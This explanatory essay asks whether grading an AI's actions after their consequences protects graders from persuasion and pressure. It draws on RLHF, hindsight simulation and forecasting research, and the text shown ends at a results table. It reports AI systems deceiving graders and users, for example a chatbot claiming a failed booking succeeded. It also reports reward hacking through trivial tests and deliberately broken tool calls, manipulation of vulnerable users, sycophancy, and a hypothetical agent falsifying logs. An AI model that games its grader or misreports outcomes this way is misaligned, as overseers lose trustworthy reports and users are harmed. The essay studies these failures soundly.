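# Does Grading an AI's Actions Only After Their Consequences Protect the Graders from Influence?

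## When an AI's action is graded, and who might press the grader

Developers train AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and software agents, partly on grades of their answers and actions. Training makes highly graded behaviour more common. The grader may be a person, an organisation or another model. Buyers also use grades to decide whether to keep using a system. A grader gives an early grade before anyone knows the action's consequences (lawyers say *ex ante*, and some AI papers say foresight) and a late grade after the consequences have appeared (*ex post*, or hindsight).

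Anyone who can sway a grader can sway what a system learns or where people use it. Late grading seems to offer natural protection, because a persuasive story counts for less once the facts are known, and there seems little point in pressuring someone about a decision already taken. Developers also have other reasons to wait. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

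In a hypothetical case, a hospital needs a new supplier of surgical gloves, and two firms, A and B, send in bids. On day 0, an AI agent reads the bids, writes a memo recommending one firm and places the order. A reviewer in the hospital's purchasing office can grade the choice on day 0, when she has only the bids and the memo, or on day 180, when she also has the delivery records, the invoices and the surgeons' complaints.

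### From a grade to a changed model

Reinforcement learning converts grades into a number, the reward, and trains the model to increase it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers adapting one of its models, describes a simple version. The software draws several responses to the same prompt, and a grader scores each one. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI is winding this service down, but the method isn't specific to it.

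Suppose the hospital's agent works through the same bids four times. It recommends A twice and B twice, and the reviewer gives 0.8 each time for A and 0.4 each time for B, so the average is 0.6. A common kind of algorithm strengthens whatever the model did in the runs that scored above the average and weakens whatever it did in the runs below, so the next version recommends A more often. The update doesn't depend on why the reviewer gave 0.8. If a misleading price comparison in the memo for A persuaded her, training strengthens misleading price comparisons along with the choice of A.

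People cannot score every response in a large training run, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a second model to score them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, the language model generates many new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score higher. The standard reward model, called the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response a score *r* and puts the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the memo for A scores 2 and the memo for B scores 1, the model predicts that the reviewer will prefer the memo for A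 about 73% of the time. The model also reproduces the reviewer's blind spots when it scores thousands of memos she never reads.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. No program can check on day 0 whether A is the right supplier, but by day 180 one could at least count the late deliveries, which is part of the appeal of waiting to grade.

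Grades can also come from ordinary use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards. Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user checks their work, so feedback will come less often but will concern a complete outcome rather than a single edit.

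### Three meanings of delay

"Delayed grading" can mean that the grader gives the grade later, that she has seen more when she gives it, or that training lets rewards from further in the future reinforce the present action. The optimisation horizon is how far ahead those rewards can be.

The date of grading doesn't determine what the reviewer knows about the consequences. She could open the file on day 180 and find only the bids and the memo, because the delivery records sit in another department. She would then know no more than she did on day 0, so a slick memo could still mislead her. She could also grade on day 0 after reading a simulated account of the next six months, a method that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call hindsight simulation.

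Suppose the agent also writes a delivery checklist on day 30 and a quarterly report on day 90, and the reviewer grades each piece of work on the day she receives it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rule for ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits an action with its own reward plus the expected later ones, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to 0, so it credits the action with r₀ alone. Now suppose firm B sends ready-made statistics that make the agent's later paperwork look impressive.

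| Supplier chosen | Grade for choice, day 0 | Grade for checklist, day 30 | Grade for report, day 90 | Credit to the choice, γ = 0 | Credit to the choice, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Myopic training favours A and full-horizon training favours B, even though the reviewer gives the same grades on the same days from the same documents. Farquhar and colleagues similarly compared different horizons under identical grading. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The grader scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, which poor programs could pass, when trained with the longer horizon but not with a one-step horizon.

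Rewarding an AI over a long horizon can also give it an incentive to influence its graders. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant whose reward is a user's total satisfaction over many interactions. Such an assistant may steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead grades each action by itself, a later change in preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it. The paper's experiments on school mathematics did not test this argument.

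The horizon is measured in steps rather than days. If the reviewer waits until day 180 and grades only the choice of supplier, and training applies that grade to that choice alone, the horizon is a single step even though the reward arrives six months later. A short horizon also doesn't determine what the grader should look at. When Farquhar and colleagues let grades depend on outcomes, gaming returned even under myopic training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces part of that work, likewise treats the horizon and the construction of the grade as separate settings. The grade can range from a pure prediction of what the agent ought to do to something close to a measurement of what it achieved. The case for waiting concerns grades given later by a grader who can see the consequences.

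### Who may want a particular grade

The agent's developer wants a high grade because other hospitals will ask how this one fared. The agent's user, the purchasing manager, wants one because a low grade reflects badly on him. The firm that won the contract wants one too. The reviewer may also have a preference, perhaps because she argued for A in a meeting. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers often pay human graders per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that a malicious grader could plant harmful examples.

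A developer may not need to pressure graders, since it decides whose grades count. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off before the sycophantic update was launched. The company launched it because evaluations and user trials looked good.

The AI is an interested party in a more disputed sense. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list as a possible pitfall that a system may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise. A model can have this incentive without any notion of a teacher. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, note that a model can collect high rewards without representing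 reward, and reserve the term reward-seeking for models whose beliefs about the grader guide what they do.

To measure it, they trained copies of the same model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. One test forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader who rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one who rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader therefore grew during training, at least on this test. The experiment did not examine whether the models would try to change the grader's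 mind, which goes well beyond adapting to the grader's supposed wishes.

Persuasion is the most obvious way to change a grade, and in the hospital it happens through the memo. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid elite debaters to research policy issues of their own choosing and then argue them in text chats with members of the public. AI systems arguing the same issues moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers include people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned system might persuade, but their subjects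 were laypeople discussing politics. A purchasing reviewer with invoices in front of her may be harder to persuade.

An AI can influence a grade without affecting the grader's reasoning by altering the evidence she reasons from. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used flat images of a three-dimensional scene to grade a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the graders could not tell this from reaching it. An AI can also keep evidence from being counted. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its software tools. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. At the hospital, an agent that keeps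 the delivery log could record late deliveries as rescheduled.

Promises and threats work regardless of the evidence. The developer might offer the purchasing office a discount on next year's licence if the review goes well, or hint that support will get slower if it does not. The reviewer's own interests can also bias her grade, even if nobody presses her.

### The argument for waiting, and its premises

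The simplest argument for late grading is that a grade can't change a decision that has already been carried out. By day 180 the hospital has signed the contract, used the gloves and paid for them. Nobody would gain by pressing the reviewer, so nobody would try, and her grade would be free of pressure.

The argument needs at least five premises that it leaves unspoken:

1. The people who might press the reviewer care only about the glove contract. A developer hoping to sell to twenty other hospitals cares about more than that.
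2. The grade has no later effects.
3. Nobody bound themselves earlier. On day 0 the developer may have signed an agreement to pay the purchasing office a rebate if the eventual grade exceeds 0.8. Such a precommitment, a binding of oneself in advance to a later act, is still in force on day 180.
4. The evidence is sound.
5. The reviewer has no stake in the answer.

Sound evidence and a disinterested reviewer matter even if all the pressure stops on day 0. If the agent falsifies a delivery log on day 40, the log will distort the grade on day 180 even if no one speaks to the reviewer in between. The reviewer's wish to have been right about A will also distort the grade.

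A grade used in training does have later effects, contrary to the premise, because it is meant to shape the next version of the model. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users were rating exchanges they had already had, but their ratings helped to shape how the new version responded to everyone else, until the company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout.

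The reviewer's grade likewise doesn't change the glove contract, but it does change the agent that will buy syringes next spring. Firm A also sells syringes, so it has a good reason to care about the grade. A reward-seeking model might too, since Højmark and colleagues allow for models that seek a grader's approval to avoid being modified. But the argument fails even if no one looks that far ahead. It assumes that whoever influences the reviewer first works out whether it will benefit them, and training involves no such calculation. If memos that flatter the reviewer have earned higher grades, the update strengthens flattery as readily on day 180 as on day 0.

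The influence of a single grade varies widely. Each of Cursor's updates draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so one user's reaction has little effect. But OpenAI told customers adapting a model that a few dozen good examples could make a difference. If the hospital adapted its agent on fifty graded purchases, the reviewer's opinion of firm A would account for one of the fifty grades behind the next version, while a memo style that reliably persuaded her could affect all fifty.

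## How seeing the outcome reduces the gain from persuasion

On day 0, the hospital's reviewer can't yet know whether the chosen firm will deliver good gloves on time. She has to predict this from the bids and the memo, and her grade can be no better than her prediction. Liang and colleagues make the same point about AI advice in general. The value of advice depends on what people do with it and what happens afterwards, so anyone who grades it immediately is implicitly predicting. Because the AI wrote part of the material the grader predicts from, it can earn a higher grade by making her expect more of whatever it recommends, as well as by recommending something better.

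Suppose purchases from firm A go well 80% of the time and purchases from firm B 60%, and the reviewer's early grade is her estimate of the chance that the purchase will go well. An honest memo for A earns 0.8. A memo for B that leaves out the firm's late deliveries convinces her that the chance is 90%, so it earns 0.9, and training reinforces both the choice of B and the omission. Now suppose she waits for the result and gives 1 to a purchase that went well and 0 to one that didn't. The omission then has no effect on the grade, because choosing B earns 0.6 on average whatever the memo says, 0.2 less than choosing A.

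Early grades encourage the model to invent or exaggerate good features and to omit or play down bad ones. Liang and colleagues call this behaviour "positive illusion" and see it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it.

Graders who are asked about the long-run effects of advice still have to predict them. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies to a person seeking advice, once by what the person would most want to hear now and once by what was most likely to help in the longer run. They made both rankings on the day of the study, so the second was a prediction. The raters in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had to imagine someone following the advice consistently for the next few months. Such questions may draw graders' attention away from a comforting tone, but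 advice that only sounds as if it will work in the long run can still score well.

### Which part of the grade the message can change

Liang and colleagues, whose final version appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, put the difference into two formulas. They start from a person's utility after a conversation that ends at step k:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

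Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the person does, θ stands for what she values, r is the reward she gets, and γ again sets how much later rewards count. N is the number of steps it takes for the consequences to appear. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility to expect if the conversation ends with the world in state s and the person in state of mind z. The state of the world includes facts she doesn't know, such as whether firm B has enough factory capacity. The two values are then:

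Foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The term b(s | z) is what the person believes about the world after the conversation. P(s | w) is the probability that a world model (a model that simulates consequences) assigns to s given the information w.

The AI's message changes z, the person's state of mind. The foresight value depends on z through both what she does next and what she believes about the world, b(s | z). A memo that overstates firm B's capacity therefore raises the foresight value by changing her beliefs, even though the capacity hasn't changed. The hindsight value depends on z only through what she does, so the message can raise it only by leading her to a decision that turns out better in the simulated world, which is the kind of influence a developer would want to reward.

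This works only if w is independent of the message. When the world model is itself a language model, the developer can keep the conversation out of its prompt. If the simulator reads that firm B has plenty of capacity and treats this as fact, persuasion can again have an effect through P(s | w). Liang and colleagues argue that when w is independent of the message, even an inaccurate simulator gives the AI no reason to distort anything, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the AI said. The AI can still benefit from those errors, however. If the simulator consistently overrates firm B, training will favour firm B whether or not the AI writes a persuasive memo.

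The paper also proves a limit on a grader's error that shrinks as she sees more of the future. The theorem assumes that she compares two courses of events and picks the better one more reliably when the difference between them is larger. If she sees N steps of consequences, her estimate of that difference is off by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total reward is 10. The maximum error is 9 when N is 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF, about 3.1 at ten steps, and 0.05 at fifty. The theorem also assumes that she sees what really happened and values it correctly, so the limit covers error from consequences she hasn't seen but not error from someone tampering with what she sees.

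### Training on simulated outcomes

Letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice before collecting their grades would be slow and hard to justify. Liang and colleagues used this theory to build Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a method that shows graders a simulated outcome instead. They tried it in three settings where a chatbot advises a customer: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and an online course platform.

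Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In every conversation the customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features, though some descriptions leave a feature unspecified. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer cannot and has to ask. He has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and in some versions he also wants the cheapest option that meets it.

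The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the grader and the world model. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. In each comparison, the simulated customer consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and said which store's service he preferred. Under immediate feedback, he judged the service from the conversations alone. Under "partial hindsight", he first learned some of the outcome, such as whether his purchase met the requirement. Under "oracle hindsight", he first received all the outcome information.

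The researchers measured success by what they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable purchase, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the required feature is 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

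They used two main training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the RLHF process already described. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly from the recorded comparisons. These are the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
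| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they had called essential. Most of them still gave the service five out of five. Satisfaction rose and utility fell as training on immediate feedback continued. PPO did significantly more harm than DPO, perhaps because it lets the chatbot keep trying new answers on the reward model.

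In one conversation, the customer needed a TV with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback assured him that a $1,010 TV had it, although the listing didn't specify the resolution, and he bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight directed him to the $1,438 TV, which did have 8K resolution.

Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course settings. Using a weaker simulator lowered utility surprisingly little, as PPO training with hindsight still reached 0.12 when Llama-2-7B served as its own world model. Some of the honesty carried over to unrelated tasks. On the hallucination tests of TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after marketplace training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after the same training with hindsight.

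### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then replaced the simulated customers with 200 people in the United States. Each person shopped for one item with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used a version trained with DPO on partial hindsight. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

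| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company choosing between these chatbots on first ratings would have had no reason to pick the one that served buyers better. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, and the average rating fell by more than a point after they learned the outcome. Among people who used the other chatbot, first ratings did correlate with true utility, and ratings barely changed afterward.

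This is good evidence that a persuasive story influences graders less once they have seen the outcome. It is also evidence about training, since the two chatbots differed only in whether the simulated graders had seen an outcome. Those graders were language models, but they seem to have been adequate substitutes for people. In a separate check of ten scenarios, with thirty people for each, the simulated customer always preferred the same store as the majority.

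### Seeing more without waiting

The median participant finished the whole study in just under five minutes. Participants received no television and spent none of their own money, and they gave the "later" rating moments after the first. The experiment therefore tested the effect of seeing an outcome but not of waiting for it. Waiting until day 180 helps the hospital's reviewer to the extent that it gives her delivery records she can trust.

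The shoppers could trust their information because the researchers supplied it and neither chatbot could change it, which met the condition that the outcome be independent of the message. Real outcomes aren't guaranteed to be independent. For example, the agent that wrote the memo might also keep the delivery log. Farquhar and colleagues saw gaming return once grades depended on outcomes, which is a reason not to assume independence.

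Even an accurate outcome shows the grader only part of what she would need to know. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told him that only the $950 machine qualified, and he bought it. The racks were adjustable, so he learned nothing afterwards that gave him reason to complain, but he scored 0.81 instead of 1 on the utility scale. Partial hindsight shows the customer only the option he chose. The reviewer has the same difficulty on day 180. She can read six months of A's delivery record, but B has none, so if a memo unfairly dismissed B, she will never see evidence of it.

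The shopping tasks also had clear answers. Once a buyer learns whether a television has 8K resolution, earlier sales talk is unlikely to change how they interpret that fact. Many outcomes need more interpretation. If the memo warned on day 0 that all suppliers were facing port delays, the reviewer may forgive late deliveries that she would otherwise have held against A. The RLHS experiments didn't test whether an earlier message can change how a grader interprets an outcome. The models were also small and dated, and stronger ones may be better at writing claims that no later fact clearly refutes.

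### Models trained on immediate user feedback

Earlier experiments showed that a model can learn to deceive graders who see little beyond the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B and trained it over several rounds on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking software returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. They would presumably have given that answer a lower rating if they had rated it after discovering that they had no ticket.

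The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Grading after the outcome would be less effective against that answer, because a user who stays at home never finds out that the booking had failed.

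A few gullible graders were enough to produce manipulation. In a scenario modelled on therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users liable to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them in behaviour such as drug use. It gave everyone else suitable advice, so the average rating would look good.

One of Williams and colleagues' scenarios suggests that collecting feedback after the user acts is not enough. A user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, consults the model, acts, and then returns to rate the conversation. The simulation gave users who took the harmful step a pleasant experience, and their good mood raised their ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that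 the set-up is unrealistic, but it illustrates a real timing problem, since a smoker who grades the advice a day later has felt the nicotine and not the lung disease. Delaying the grade helps only if it comes after the consequences that matter, which may arrive long after the pleasant ones.

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is the best-known case from a widely used product. The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings, along with other changes, including to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI later said that the updated GPT-4o not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, the company had given the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. None of these measures shows whether the advice worked out, and OpenAI's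 pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

The case fits the theory, though it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift, but neither of its accounts separates their effect from that of the other changes. Immediate feedback also had some value. After two days of watching early use, including user feedback, the company was convinced that something was wrong, and it notes that a thumbs-down usually means a bad answer. Its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with users who had acted on impulsive advice and regretted it, but users who went on enjoying the flattery would still report being satisfied.

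### Ratings before and after acting on advice

Studies of real users have produced more mixed results than the shopping experiment. The largest, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used a language model to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs or make his moral judgments or personal decisions for him. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for these conversations, but well below average where the text suggested that the user had already acted on the chatbot's judgment or sent a message it had drafted.

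This result resembles the shoppers' change of heart but is weaker evidence. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time. They often relied on expressions of regret to identify which users had acted, and people who express regret will naturally give worse ratings. Anthropic adds that people tend to rate conversations that stand out, so the sample probably contains too many very good and very bad ones.

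Users who had adopted false beliefs were an exception. Sharma and colleagues found markers of real harm among these users, some of whom came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, ended relationships or confronted supposed plotters. They still rated the conversations better than average, and most kept their false beliefs. Seeing the outcome can correct a grader's judgment only if she recognises that it contradicts what she was told, and someone convinced of a conspiracy may well read it as confirmation.

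Other studies did follow up with the same people. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a goal-setting chatbot with a questionnaire and a control condition, and asked participants how likely they were to recommend what they had used. The chatbot's ratings were 0.86 standard deviations above the control condition's at first and 0.32 above two weeks later. Yet the chatbot helped people make progress towards their goals, so the drop looks more like fading enthusiasm than people discovering that the advice was bad. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month and found that an AI that sought a relationship with them lifted their mood more during conversations than an AI that avoided one. This effect shrank with repetition, and the relationship-seeking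 AI did not improve their psychological or social health.

An AI's appeal doesn't always fade with time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or used no AI. People usually preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It came largely from people feeling understood, and hardly from their becoming more certain about the matter they discussed. Later events can't disprove a feeling of being understood the way a delivery record can disprove a forecast about gloves.

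Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of early and late judgments in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to discuss a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for twenty minutes or to chat with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, they gave answers similar to those the hobby group gave about suggestions from their own chats. The advice group had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Early measures can therefore also be too negative, perhaps because talking about a problem is unpleasant.

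People who had followed the advice rated its effect about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and the gap was the same whether the advice concerned a serious problem or a hobby. A message that gets more people to act might therefore receive better late ratings even if its advice is no better. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them, although sycophancy as a whole made no clear difference. But Luettgau and colleagues controlled neither the flattery nor the decision to follow advice, so people who were already keen to change something may have been more likely both to act and to feel better afterwards.

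## What it costs to train on outcomes that arrive late

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment learned within moments how their purchases had turned out, because the researchers already knew. The hospital's reviewer has to wait six months, during which many other things affect the result and the agent itself may change. Simulating outcomes avoids the wait, but a developer who wants real outcomes has to accept the noise and delay.

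### Which action earned the grade

By day 180 the agent has chosen a supplier, set delivery dates, answered the firm's emails and reordered when stocks ran low. If the reviewer gives the whole six months a 0.5, that score doesn't show which of these actions deserve credit or blame. Working that out is known as credit assignment. The simplest method credits each action with everything that came after it. This is right on average, because events that an action didn't affect are equally likely whichever action the agent chose. But each result still includes those events, so it takes many results to average them out.

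Suppose choosing A instead of B adds 1 point to a purchase's total score, while unrelated events, such as a flu outbreak or a port strike, add or subtract 1 point at random every day. After one day, this noise has a standard deviation of 1. Because the daily changes are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching about 13.4 after 180 days. The number of purchases needed to detect A's advantage grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the hospital would need 180 times as many purchases if it scored them after 180 days instead of one.

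*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case named after the morning decision to carry an umbrella. An episode lasts 50 steps, and only the first action matters. The final reward is 0.02 if that action was right and −0.02 if it was wrong. Every earlier step gives a random reward of either −0.08 or 0.12. Together these random rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.7, more than 17 times the 0.04 difference the agent is supposed to learn from.

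Many widely used algorithms, such as actor-critic algorithms, train a second model, the critic, to predict the reward still to come. They credit an action mainly for changes in that prediction soon afterwards. Hindsight credit assignment instead trains a model to estimate, from the reward that followed, how likely the agent was to have taken each action. It then divides this estimate by how often the agent takes that action anyway. Suppose the agent chooses firms A and B equally often, but only 20% of the purchases with bad delivery records came from A. A bad record then counts against A with a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and against B with a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Flu outbreaks are equally common after both choices, so both weights are 1 and an outbreak favours neither firm.

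Ramesh and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simple game where delay and noise can vary separately. The agent moves a paddle to catch a fruit falling down a grid 40 squares high, and receives a final reward of 1 for a catch or −1 for a miss. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, and the earlier it freezes, the longer the gap between the agent's last useful action and the result. Every step before the last also gives a meaningless random reward, of plus or minus 1.5 in the noisy version and plus or minus 0.5 in the quieter one.

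With high noise and a freeze after four steps, the actor-critic algorithm failed almost entirely, while the researchers' hindsight method did well. Actor-critic was competitive with high noise but no early freeze, and with low noise it was the strongest method at nearly every delay, including long ones. Delay did the most damage when a lot of irrelevant reward came between the action and its result. It could therefore do less damage if the hospital's reviewer graded the gloves on defect rates, which depend mostly on the supplier, than if she graded them on how satisfied the wards were that winter.

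The hindsight method did far worse than the actor-critic algorithm at landing a simulated spacecraft, a task with quick and informative feedback. It also needs fresh data, because what a result reveals about past actions changes as the agent changes its behaviour.

### Two rounds a year

If each round of training needs grades for the version of the agent that the previous round produced, a 180-day delay allows about two rounds a year, while a one-day delay allows 365. Suppose every round removes a tenth of the agent's remaining errors. Fewer than a tenth of the original errors remain after 22 rounds, which take 22 days with a one-day delay and almost 11 years with a 180-day delay. Buying gloves for a hundred hospitals at once would reduce noise by providing more grades per round, but it would not increase the number of rounds per year.

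The developer could instead update the agent every day, using whatever grades have come in. Each grade would describe a version 180 updates old. At the fastest pace Cursor reports for its coding model, one release every five hours, the grade would be 864 releases out of date. Even an accurate grade of the old version could be a poor guide to changing the current one, because it might penalize a habit the agent no longer has and would miss any habit it has picked up since.

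### Forecasting, the most favourable case

Late grades are most reliable when the outcome is clear and the AI can't affect it. Forecasting news events comes close to meeting both conditions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training language models to forecast events that resolve to "objective outcomes that are independent of the model".

The model reads a question, such as whether a law will pass by June, and gives a probability p. Once the answer is known, y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the reward is −(p − y)². The average of (p − y)² is the Brier score, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the probability it believes. For example, if the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while an exaggerated 95% has 0.27. Eloquent reasoning raises the reward only if it leads to a more accurate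 forecast.

Most of these projects avoid the wait by using events that have already happened. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, consider waiting too slow for training, so they ask a language model about events that happened after its knowledge ends but whose outcomes they already know. They generated some 52,000 questions with short answers, usually a name or a place, from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. They avoided yes/no questions because a model can get those right about half the time with bad reasoning, which is another source of noise.

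If a model is trained on past events, the articles and questions can reveal the answer. When the researchers skipped the step that removes such hints, training made the model worse at forecasting. A later version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, likewise reports that training on uncurated questions lowered performance. The questions also go out of date, because newer models' training data already includes the answers.

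Three other projects trained on events that had already resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and gave the model news headlines from before each forecast. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a similar project by the forecasting company Mantic, which gave the model more thorough research. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for evidence itself and had it forecast each event on several dates, so one outcome could be used to grade several forecasts.

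| Project | Model | Training questions | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 10,000 real, about 100,000 generated | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | Metaculus score (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasting tasks | Brier score for several possible answers (lower is better) | 0.731 | 0.626 |

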